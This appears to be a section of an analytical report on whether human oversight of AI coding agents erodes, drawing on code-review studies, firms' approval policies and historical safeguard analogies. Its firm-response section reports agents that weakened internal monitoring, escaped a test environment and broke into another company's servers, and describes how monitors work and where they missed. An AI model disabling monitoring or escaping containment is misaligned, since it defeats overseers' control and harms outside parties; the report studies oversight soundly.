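A prompt can be useful even when the developer approves it. A developer who reads the prompts learns which files the agent changed, which servers it contacted and what it tried before it succeeded. She can later use this to answer a reviewer's questions or find the cause of a fault. Anthropic reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, so users now have fewer chances to learn these things. Anthropic also notes that supervising an agent by stepping in when it goes wrong works only if users can notice the problem, which gets harder as agents write more ambitious commands.

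This loss would appear in the formula as a higher miss rate at a later layer. In the earlier example, tests and review missed 40% of harmful actions. If the firm drops the prompt and that figure rises to 50% because developers understand less, 250 of 1,000 harmful actions get through instead of 173. This 45% increase is nearly three times what the loss of the prompt alone would cause. With the classifier in place, the same decline in understanding would raise the total only from 22 to about 28. A good replacement can therefore make up for a considerable loss of understanding, at least for the kinds of harm the classifier detects.

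How much understanding users lose is uncertain. People who approve prompts without reading them learn little from them, and developers can still learn about the work by reading the plan beforehand or the finished code. Anthropic's experiment counted only whether testers approved the command. Yan asked participants how well they understood what was happening and how much control they felt they had. Neither rating differed reliably between those who approved each action and those who set rules in advance, although the second group let through much more overreach. A firm that wants to know whether its developers still understand their agents' work would need to test them on it, because their own sense of control could be misleading.

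## Code review: individual reviewers and whole projects moving in opposite directions

Code review is the best available test of whether people's habits predict what their organisations do, because researchers have measured it at both levels. When a programmer or an agent proposes a change to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub, someone else can review it before it is merged, and the site records whether the reviewer approved it, asked for changes or only commented. During the first half of 2025, people who regularly reviewed agents' changes came to approve more of them and comment less. But from the middle of that year, the share of agents' changes that open-source projects merged without any human review fell.

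### Reviewers approve more and comment less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes in popular public projects. They made 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025. The study split each person's reviews at the midpoint in time and found that approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change. Even at the end, more than half of reviews were comments without a verdict.

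The same paper also reports a rise of 14.5 percentage points, which compares the ends of the trend instead of its halves. Yu and colleagues pooled the reviews, ordered them by how much experience the reviewer had with agents' changes, and divided them into ten groups. Approval was 27.9% in the first group and 42.4% in the last. The average was 29.3% for the first five groups and 36.7% for the last five, a rise of only 7.4 points. When a rate rises by equal steps across ten groups, the gap between the halves is five ninths of the gap between the ends.

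The ten groups may also contain different people. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, gives nearly identical figures for the groups, based on the 173 people with at least 20 reviews. The papers' descriptions fit two ways of forming the groups. If each person's own reviews were divided into tenths, everyone appears in every group. If the groups were based on the raw number of reviews completed, only the busiest people appear in the last group, and part of the rise could come from the change in who is included. The early-to-late comparison is safer because it compares people with themselves. It shows a rise of 6.1 points when averaged over reviewers instead of reviews.

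Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, down from 1.01 per review in the first group to 0.79 in the last. Those whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate was stable wrote as many as before. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which reviewers look less closely after many uneventful approvals. But an approval needs fewer comments than an objection does, so some of the drop would occur even if everybody read just as carefully. The follow-up also found that the remaining comments were as long, as varied and as technically specific as earlier ones.

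Yu and colleagues consider two other explanations. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that agents' code deserved more trust, or a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which fits a backlog. Several checks narrow the possibilities:

- Reviewers did not become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approval of people's changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, by which time reviewers approved agents' changes about ten points more often.
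- The changes did not get smaller, so they were probably not much easier to review.
- People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts. This counts against an improvement in one agent, but all of these agents received updates in 2025 and may have improved together.
- A statistical model attributed the rise to each reviewer's experience and almost none of it to the date. For any one reviewer, however, experience and the date increase together, which makes them hard to separate.

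None of these checks measures whether the agents' code got better. If it did, some or all of the extra approval was justified.

### Projects leave fewer changes unreviewed

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) measured how many changes nobody reviewed, which Yu and colleagues couldn't do because they studied only reviewed changes. The researchers started from 16,317 public projects that had at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and had received changes from both agents and people between May and November 2025. They drew a sample of 3,000, balanced by how busy the projects were and how much agents contributed, and were able to retrieve 2,860. They then collected each project's full history up to February 2026, for a total of more than 2.5 million proposed changes.

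The share of agents' merged changes that had no review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to roughly 12% in February 2026, while the share for people's changes stayed at about 14%. Agarwal and colleagues observe that the decline for agents runs opposite to the habituation in Yu's data.

Most projects had little room to improve. The paper's appendix shows that the median project's no-review rate was near zero in every month, for both agents' and people's changes. The high pooled rate came from a minority of projects. In May 2025, 34% of the projects with agent-written changes merged all of those changes without review. That share had fallen to 13% by February 2026.

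Part of the fall in the no-review rate may be a composition effect. Among projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. If agents moved from writing tests to fixing bugs, the rate would fall without any project becoming stricter. Careful projects may also have adopted agents later than careless ones.

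Some projects seem to have become stricter on purpose. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hora and Robbes that found policies on AI contributions in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred projects. About three quarters of those policies required human involvement. Nobody has yet shown that such policies caused the fall in unreviewed changes.

### Who counts as a reviewer

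Agarwal and colleagues count a change as reviewed even if the only person who looked at it was the developer who ran the agent. The table shows who took part in reviews, averaged across projects over the whole period. Its figures for unreviewed changes are higher than the February ones because it includes the early months and gives small projects the same weight as large ones.

| Humans who took part in the review | Agents' changes | People's changes |
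|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the change's author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' changes receive more independent review than people's depends on whether the agent is treated as the author or as a tool. If it is the author, the developer who ran it is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' changes receive independent review, compared with 48% of people's. If it is a tool, the developer is checking their own work, and the figure for agents' changes drops to 25.4% in the same data.

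The better definition depends on what the review is for. A developer who ran an agent is well placed to notice that it did something they never asked for, but less likely to notice that the request itself was a mistake. Their review also doesn't teach any colleague how the new code works. Agarwal and colleagues found that review by a second person grew only modestly. Most of the fall in the no-review rate came from developers looking at changes that previously nobody had looked at, often their own agent's.

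Other agents also do much of the reviewing. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written changes in popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, about 23% were reviewed only by other agents, and 16% had some human participation.

Those numbers look much worse than Agarwal's, but they include changes that projects never merged, and they count a silent approval as no review. They also depend on which projects are counted. In the projects from which Duma and colleagues also had human-written changes, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' changes and 30.8% of human-written ones, so the low overall figure can't simply mean that reviewers neglect agents' work. Within these projects, though, about a quarter of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting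 error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

Agents' code reviews seem less useful than people's. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions, a significantly higher rate than for agents' suggestions. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 45% of the changes that only agents had commented on and 68% of those that only people had commented on. Of 98 abandoned changes with only agent comments, 60% had comments that mostly raised no significant problem. The merge rates are harder to interpret because people may choose to comment on changes they already want.

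Public records can also omit human work. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged changes by hand. In 79%, they saw no feedback that led to revisions and no corrections by a reviewer. They saw such involvement in 29 of 49 changes by Copilot but only 1 of 167 by Codex. Some Codex users may have asked for revisions privately, before the change reached GitHub, since it is unlikely that they care so much less about their code than Copilot users do.

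Records can also overstate human work. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where engineers' accounts gave 72% of the approvals under a new review rule. One engineer said that agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, leaving the engineer to decide whether to post them. GitHub records this as a human approval, although the engineer described the job as moving "away from reading code and more towards decisions".

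Studies disagree about whether agents' or people's changes attract more discussion. Agarwal and colleagues found that half of agents' changes received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found more comments on agents' changes, though the difference was negligible. Counting bots' comments in one study but not the other could produce such a conflict, because agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' changes in Duma's sample.

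### Coverage multiplied by depth

The trends in Yu's and Agarwal's data can both be real because they describe different things. Agarwal measured coverage, *c*, the share of changes that a human reviews. Yu's comment counts are a rough guide to depth, *d*, the share of defects that a review finds in the changes it covers. If defects are spread evenly across changes, then:

share of defects caught = *c* × *d*

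When coverage rises from 50% to 86%, each review would have to become about 42% less effective to cancel the gain in the share of problems caught. If effectiveness fell by 22%, as the number of comments did, human review would still catch about a third more than before.

The number of missed defects can grow at the same time. The next table assumes that one change in ten has a defect, that reviews originally caught 60% of them, and that agents' output triples.

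| | Mid-2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' changes merged per month | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Changes with a defect | 100 | 300 |
| Coverage | 50% | 86% |
| Depth | 60% | 46.8% |
| Share of defects caught | 30% | 40% |
| Defects missed | 70 | 179 |

Review catches a larger share of defects, but two and a half times as many get through. With these figures, the number of missed defects rises whenever output grows by more than about 17%. Maintainers who judge review by the rate of failures per change would be pleased with it, even though users would experience more failures in total.

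The 42% margin shrinks if projects were already reviewing their riskiest changes. Suppose the half of changes they reviewed in mid-2025 contained 80% of the defects, and the 86% they reviewed later contained 95%. A 16% fall in depth would then cancel the gain from wider coverage, and a 22% fall would reduce the share of defects caught from 48% to about 44%. The low review rate for changes to tests suggests that projects do choose what to review in this way, so assuming that defects are spread evenly probably overstates the margin.

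The two trends also may not have occurred together. Yu's data end in July 2025, around when the fall in Agarwal's no-review rate begins, and the samples come from different sets of projects. Reviewers may have relaxed in early 2025 and become more careful again once projects tightened their habits. Or shallower review may have caused part of the rise in coverage, since a reviewer with a fixed amount of time can cover more changes by spending less time on each.

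Even so, someone who saw only Yu's results in July 2025 might well have predicted the opposite of what happened in Agarwal's sample, where projects went on to merge less of agents' work unreviewed. That prediction would have been an example of the atomistic fallacy, at least for open-source projects and for review coverage.

### Later data and a private firm

More recent data show no further improvement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers 2,135 public projects run by organisations that develop AI. It counts only formal reviews by a human other than the author, a stricter standard than Agarwal's. From October 2025 to June 2026, the share of AI-assisted changes with such a review varied between 62% and 79% with no clear trend. For other changes it stayed close to 80%.

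Reviewers in these projects also commented less. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on other changes. Much of this is because changes got bigger. Dividing the study's totals by the number of reviewed changes gives about 1.45 comments per change in March 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, a fall of 24%. That is close to the 22% that Yu and colleagues found, but the fall was about the same for changes with no detected use of AI, so habituation to agents can't easily explain all of it. Some of those changes may have involved AI that left no trace.

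Accounts that submit very large numbers of changes look more worrying. Reviewers checked 48% of these accounts' merged changes in March 2024 and only 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged changes roughly tripled. With them included, overall review coverage fell from about 77% to 68%. But in the 332 projects that were active in every quarter of the study, coverage of these accounts' changes fell only from 49% to 44% over the same period. Most of the drop from 48% to 20% therefore reflects a change in which projects were active. Bodkin and colleagues didn't check how much of this high-volume work came from AI.

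All of these projects are public, but the erosion hypothesis is mainly about firms. The best evidence from inside a firm is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double their output of merged changes.

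There, the share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed at around half. AI review expanded from 19% of changes to 84%. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. If human reviewers covered 89% of changes in early 2025, then for every 11 changes that no human reviewed then, there were about 99 by April 2026.

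The median reviewer at this company still commented on about three changes a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before. The share of changes with comments fell mainly because people's capacity to comment didn't grow with the volume of code. A manager who tracked how many comments each reviewer wrote would not have noticed this decline.

One company can't show what firms in general do, and this one was unusually keen on AI and put no limits on its use. But the pressure is common. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code, and half required additional human review for high-risk changes. If the company did the same, its coverage of the changes that matter most could be much higher than the overall 68%.

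Whether the company's oversight became less effective depends on how good the AI reviewers are. Suppose human reviews find 60% of defects throughout, and human and AI reviewers miss defects independently. The AI reviewers would have to find about 31% of the defects in the changes they read to make up for the loss of human coverage. They would have to find more if human reviews also became less thorough, or if human and AI reviewers tend to miss the same defects.

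He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are some evidence that AI review, or better code, made up for the lost human review. They are weak evidence about rare and serious defects, which may stay hidden for months, so developers would fix few of them within the two weeks the researchers checked.

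## How institutions respond when people switch safeguards off

Projecting a trend in users' approval settings assumes that the rules around those settings stay the same, but administrators, managers and vendors can see the trend too and may change the rules in response. Anthropic, for example, had its own figures on bypassing when it made auto mode the default in August 2026.

### Why a trend may not survive a change of rules

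The economist Robert Lucas made the general point in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists were forecasting the effects of new policies with equations fitted to past data. Lucas objected that those equations describe how people behaved under the old policy, and that people may behave differently under a new one. In one of his examples, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, so it seemed that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But if a government keeps inflation high on purpose, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment disappears.

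Lucas wrote the numbers that describe people's behaviour as a function of the policy in force. For coding agents, let *s* be the share of a firm's sessions in full bypass, *h* the number of actions per hour that would need approval in Manual mode, and *λ* the firm's rules. Then, in a simple version:

*s* = *θ*(*λ*) × *h*

Suppose an analyst studies a firm where anyone may use bypass, and finds that each extra action per hour (*h*) adds two percentage points (*θ*) to the bypass share. If *h* is about to double from 10 to 20, the analyst will forecast a rise from 20% to 40%. But if the firm forbids bypass, *θ* and the share both fall to zero. If it offers auto mode instead, irritated developers have another way to avoid prompts, so *θ* might fall to half a point and the share to 10%.

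Users also adapt to the new rule. Developers who can't use bypass may write an allow-rule that covers every Python command, or run the agent from a personal account. The firm's logs would then show no bypass, but supervision might be no better than before.

Lucas's argument also applies to reassuring data. If a firm has had no serious accidents while people reviewed every change, it knows only that its agents are safe with review. If it drops review because of that record, it is assuming that a relation it observed under the old rules will hold under the new ones.

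### Firms that tightened their rules

A firm that learns its staff are bypassing a safeguard can enforce it more strictly, replace it with something they mind less, or accept the bypass as normal. Amazon Web Services (AWS) chose stricter rules after a December 2025 interruption to a tool customers use to track their spending. The Stack reports that AWS blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions and denied that AI was the cause, but introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". A senior Amazon employee had told the Financial Times that engineers let an AI agent fix a problem without intervening, and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". AWS didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

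Press reports also say that Amazon's retail business introduced a stricter rule, which Amazon denies. Its website had four severe incidents in one week of March 2026, one of which stopped shoppers from checking out for six hours. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, said senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds CNBC's report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. According to the Financial Times, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference was deleted before the meeting to discuss them.

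Amazon calls the reports of new approval requirements false in a statement that *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates to March 11. The company acknowledges that in one of the incidents, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that it has since updated its internal guidance.

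Both accounts could be largely true. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that never came into force, and "controlled friction" could slow every change to critical systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Amazon itself confirms the AWS peer review, but it isn't established that the company tightened oversight by requiring senior sign-off. Still, if the reports about Treadwell's email are accurate, a senior manager responded to outages by planning more human review, which the erosion hypothesis would not predict at a company that was cutting staff and urging its engineers to use AI.

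### Firms that replaced the prompt

According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode to stop its engineers, who were tired of permission prompts, from drifting towards full bypass. Vorwerck reports that one Gusto team found a blocked action in about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. The figure doesn't show how many blocks were correct, but most of those actions would have run in full bypass. An analyst who extrapolated from the engineers' earlier drift would have missed the company's response.

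Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, disliked approving prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous for security and legal reasons. Before auto mode existed, he started building a substitute that sent each action to a small AI model, automatically approved the routine 90% and referred sensitive ones to a person. His annoyance led to a new safeguard, probably because Nuro had ruled out skipping the prompts, whereas the erosion hypothesis treats such annoyance as a warning about institutions.

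Garner Health's staff kept lists of approved commands by hand before auto mode became the company-wide default. The teams that work on its core intellectual property had been the most sceptical about skipping permissions, and they now adjust how strict the classifier is for their own work. Teams can therefore have different levels of protection under the same company-wide default.

OpenAI first offered its staff a replacement, Codex's counterpart to auto mode, called Auto-review, and later made it compulsory. In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues reported that Auto-review already accounted for most of the company's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text processed. Sessions in Auto-review stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than those in manual mode. By October, OpenAI required Auto-review for all internal Codex use, according to Help Net Security's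 *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

That month, OpenAI had to respond to agents that switched safeguards off themselves, in two incidents that The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates to October 3 and 6. Both agents were doing ordinary coding tasks when they interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring. OpenAI then gave Auto-review specific instructions to block such attempts. It also plans to require a safety case, or documented argument that monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload, and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short.

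OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes the wider monitoring system. AI reviewers examine what agents write and do, and pass suspicious cases to an AI investigator, which can alert a person. The most urgent alerts typically reach security and training staff within 15 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. In September, the system took 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated training environment, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused some frontier model training while it strengthened containment.

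In this system, people mostly get involved after an alert, whereas a permission prompt would have involved them before the action. A response after eighteen minutes may be soon enough to stop an intrusion that unfolds over a day, but it is far too late for a leaked password.

The monitoring also had a serious gap until an accident exposed it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI hadn't switched on its misalignment monitors for those tests. When the company later ran the recorded behaviour through improved monitors, they raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI designed this replay knowing what had happened, so the result probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked. The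 episode partly supports the institutional-containment reply, because OpenAI tightened its oversight after the failure, but by then its agents had already broken into another company's servers.

### A firm that made less human review official

Firms seldom announce that they knowingly let people skip a check, so the best-documented case of acceptance is a deliberate one, from Anthropic's Claude Code team. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of a post that Anthropic published in October 2026, describes how the team decides when a person must approve a change. An AI classifier first rates the risk.

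| Risk | Examples | Human approvals required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal-only features | None, if the automated checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code | Two |

The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. It has accepted that nobody else will look at much of the code, and it relies on automated review, staged releases and quick reversals to limit the damage. It also tracks how often it undoes changes and incidents occur. If those rates rise, the team will conclude that it has only moved the work elsewhere and hasn't saved any human time.

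Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have undone 20% more changes in total. The falling share is encouraging, but Anthropic sells the tools involved, and other improvements may have contributed to the drop.

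Other firms can now copy the arrangement. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes a product that approves routine changes under a policy each team writes. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run it in an observe-only mode. If many firms adopt similar policies from one vendor, their decisions to drop human approval won't be independent, and a flaw in the vendor's approach could affect all of them.

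### The seat-belt interlock

The AI cases are too recent to show whether oversight lasts. Other safeguards that people bypassed have longer histories, and seat belts are the most encouraging example.

From August 1973, United States regulators in effect required nearly every new car to have an interlock, a device that stopped the car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Some drivers sat on top of fastened belts or had the device disconnected. In a study published in 1975, Leon Robertson observed drivers in several cities and found that about 59% wore belts in 1974 models, which had the interlock, compared with 28% in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a warning light. About four in ten drivers of the 1974 models had therefore found a way round the interlock. After many complaints, Congress barred regulators in October 1974 from requiring the device.

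A forecaster who looked only at drivers would have been right for ten years to expect most people to go on ignoring their seat belts. National surveys put belt use at about 14% in 1984. In December of that year, New York's law, the first in the country to make adults wear belts, took effect. Federal regulators had already announced that they would require airbags or automatic belts unless states with two thirds of the population passed belt laws, which gave carmakers a strong reason to lobby for such laws. Belt use rose to 42% in 1987, 71% in 2000 and about 91% in 2024. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that belts saved nearly 15,000 lives in 2017.

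Congress first gave in when people bypassed the safeguard, but the states later achieved the same goal another way. The erosion hypothesis therefore held up well for the first decade but poorly for the next four. People who expect institutions to regain control of AI agents also need to say how soon, because the agents could do great harm during a ten-year gap.

Seat belt use was also easier to enforce, because police can see from the roadside whether a driver is wearing a belt, while nobody can see whether a developer read a prompt before approving it. Drivers who don't wear seat belts mostly endanger themselves, whereas a developer's mistake may harm customers.

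### Drug alerts in hospitals

Drug alerts resemble permission prompts more closely. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can usually dismiss the warning. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts, depending on the study.

Many of these overrides were sensible. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts shown to doctors treating outpatients. The doctors overrode 52.6% of the alerts, and the researchers judged about half of a sample of those overrides to be appropriate. In an intensive-care study by Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018), about 82% of overrides were appropriate, but actual or potential harm was about six times as common after the inappropriate ones. Neither a high override rate nor a 97% approval rate for prompts shows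 how many of the decisions were mistakes.

Some hospitals responded by sorting alerts by severity. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same information about drug interactions. Doctors complied with 100% of the most severe warnings at the centre that sorted its alerts, compared with 34% at the other. The first centre's software didn't let doctors override those warnings, so the 100% mostly reflects that restriction. But doctors there could override moderately severe warnings, and they still complied with 29% of them, compared with 10% at the other centre. Fewer interruptions may have made them more attentive, though the two centres could have differed in other ways.

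Stricter rules can also cause harm. In a randomised trial, Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that nearly always blocked doctors from ordering a certain antibiotic together with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Doctors gave up the order in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers still stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

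Hospitals kept improving their systems. David Classen and colleagues (2020) analysed a national test that gives hospital software simulated dangerous orders. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, although many dangerous orders still got through.

It is less clear whether these changes reduced harm to patients. Teryl Nuckols and colleagues (2014) pooled studies of hospitals that replaced paper orders with computer ordering, and found about half as many preventable drug injuries. This figure reflects the whole move from paper to computers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of revising alerts that doctors ignored. Research on those revisions has mostly measured how doctors respond to alerts, and much less often harm to patients. The history of drug alerts is therefore good evidence that institutions respond to mass overriding, but weaker evidence that their responses work.

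### Deepwater Horizon and Challenger

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 of the 126 people on board. In July, Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the general alarm had been in "inhibited" mode for about a year. Sensors still reported fire and gas to a control panel, but the alarm wouldn't sound unless someone triggered it. Williams said managers didn't want false alarms to wake the crew at night. Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that the setting was deliberate and followed accepted maritime practice.

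If so, the company had accepted the bypass as normal. A national commission attributed the blowout itself to faulty cement, a misread pressure test and poor management. The inhibited alarm could only have affected how much warning the crew received. Williams also testified that a colleague had told him the whole fleet bypassed another gas-safety system. If that is true, many rigs had the same habit and only one exploded, so the habit alone was a poor predictor of disaster.

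*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, explains how an organisation can come to accept such risks. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The rubber seals in these joints were not supposed to suffer any heat damage. Engineers first found heat damage to a seal after a flight in November 1981. They analysed it and decided the risk was acceptable, and the flights continued. By January 1986 they had found damage in joints of this type after seven of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters they could inspect. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, and the engineers came to judge new damage against earlier damage instead of the original design.

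Rehberger warns that firms using AI risk the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. Vaughan stressed that NASA's engineers mostly followed its procedures and that formal reviews approved each decision. The process therefore doesn't need individuals to break rules, so a survey of personal habits could miss it completely. Vaughan's account supports the claim that institutions can lose their safeguards, but weakens the claim that individual habits give early warning of that loss.

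NASA's record of safe flights was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Challenger's last flight followed 24 successful shuttle missions. If each mission had the same independent chance of disaster, *p*, the chance of 24 straight successes would be (1 − *p*)²⁴, which is still 5% when *p* is about 12%. So by the usual statistical standard, 24 successes don't rule out a disaster rate of one flight in eight or nine.

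The same reasoning applies to firms that drop human review. At this standard, a period of any length without disasters is compatible with an average of up to about three disasters in another period with the same amount of work. The amount of work may also grow. According to @IT, the number of changes merged each day into Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. A month without a disaster at the May volume would be compatible with an average of up to 36 a month at the September volume. The Claude Code team tracks how often it undoes changes and can reverse its policy when the rate rises, which protects well against frequent small failures but gives little warning of rare and serious ones.

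### What so few cases can show

The history of seat belts shows that a society can recover after people widely defeat a safeguard. Deepwater Horizon and Challenger show that institutions don't always correct a dangerous habit in time. But these cases can't show how often either outcome occurs, because they are well known for how they ended.

If 10 of 1,000 rigs with inhibited alarms had a serious accident, investigators would find an inhibited alarm in all 10 cases, and nobody would investigate the other 990. Learning whether the practice is dangerous would also require the accident rate on rigs with their alarms on. If that rate were also 10 in 1,000, inhibiting the alarms would have made no difference to the number of accidents.

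Accident histories tend to make tolerated bypassing look more dangerous than it is, while vendors' stories about AI make firms look more responsible than they are. Vendors publicise their careful customers, and a firm that tolerates full bypass has no reason to draw attention to it. A fairer test would list all the firms where bypassing was common on a particular date, before anyone knew the outcomes, and follow them all.

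## From firms to societies: competition, law and concentrated stakes

A complete record of every firm would show how each one's oversight changed, but it wouldn't directly show how a society's oversight changed, because firms also grow, shrink and close. Suppose two firms do all of an economy's agent work, and one catches 90% of harmful actions while the other catches 60%. If the more careful firm does 70% of the work, average effective oversight is 81%. If its share falls to 40%, the average drops to 72%, although neither firm has changed its oversight. The share of harmful actions that get through rises from 19% to 28%, an increase of nearly half.

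### Change within firms and shifts between them

Let *s* be a firm's share of the work, *o* its effective oversight and *O* the average across the economy. If harmful actions occur in proportion to work, then, adding over every firm *i*:

*O* = Σ *s*ᵢ*o*ᵢ

The change in *O* between two dates splits exactly into two sums. Here Δ marks a change, and a bar marks the average of the earlier and later values:

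Δ*O* = Σ *s̄*ᵢΔ*o*ᵢ + Σ *ō*ᵢΔ*s*ᵢ

The first sum is the within-firm part, which comes from firms changing their own oversight. The second is the between-firm part, which comes from work moving between firms. In the example, the within-firm part is zero and the between-firm part is 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.6 × 0.3, or −0.09.

The two parts can have opposite signs. Suppose that while the work was moving, the careful firm improved from 0.9 to 0.92 and the other from 0.6 to 0.65. The within-firm part would be about +0.034 and the between-firm part about −0.086, so the average would still fall, to 0.76. Both firms could truthfully tell a regulator that they had improved, even though a larger share of harmful actions was getting through.

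How companies such as Amazon and OpenAI responded to incidents is evidence only about oversight within firms. Even if all of that evidence is sound, competition could still erode oversight if careful firms lose business.

### How competition could erode oversight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., January 2025) predicts that firms with strict human oversight will lose out to firms that hand more control to AI, perhaps until the strict firms can no longer compete. It also predicts that close human oversight will work badly even where firms pay for it, because AI will do too much work too fast for people to follow.

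They describe other pressures in the same direction. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay taxes and meet safety standards for human workers but not for AI. And once people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it, so fewer people can check the work.

The speed of the shift would depend on how much faster the lax firms grow. A careful firm's share falls from 70% to 40% once its rival has outgrown it by a factor of 3.5. That takes about 26 years if the rival grows 5% faster each year, and about seven years if it grows 20% faster.

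Human oversight can cost more than using the AI model itself. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding about one bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, and use of the AI model made up 20% to 25%. This is a single workflow, and it may have attracted attention because its oversight costs were unusually high.

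A firm that checks less also pays for more accidents. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a careful firm spends $1 more per action on checking than its rival. The careful firm lets through 10% of harmful actions and the rival 40%, so the rival lets through 0.3 more harmful actions per 1,000. The careful firm has lower total costs if each harmful action costs the firm responsible more than about $3,300 ($1,000 ÷ 0.3). If firms pay for only a third of the harm and their customers or strangers bear the rest, the harm must exceed $10,000 for careful checking to save the firm money. Liability law and insurance can therefore change which firm has lower costs, even without regulation specific to AI.

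The price of checking matters just as much. If an automated classifier does the same job for one cent per action, the break-even point falls from $3,300 to about $33. Competition would then tend to remove human checks while rewarding firms that keep effective oversight high. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that competition threatens human involvement, but this would weaken effective oversight only if the cheaper substitutes were worse than human checks.

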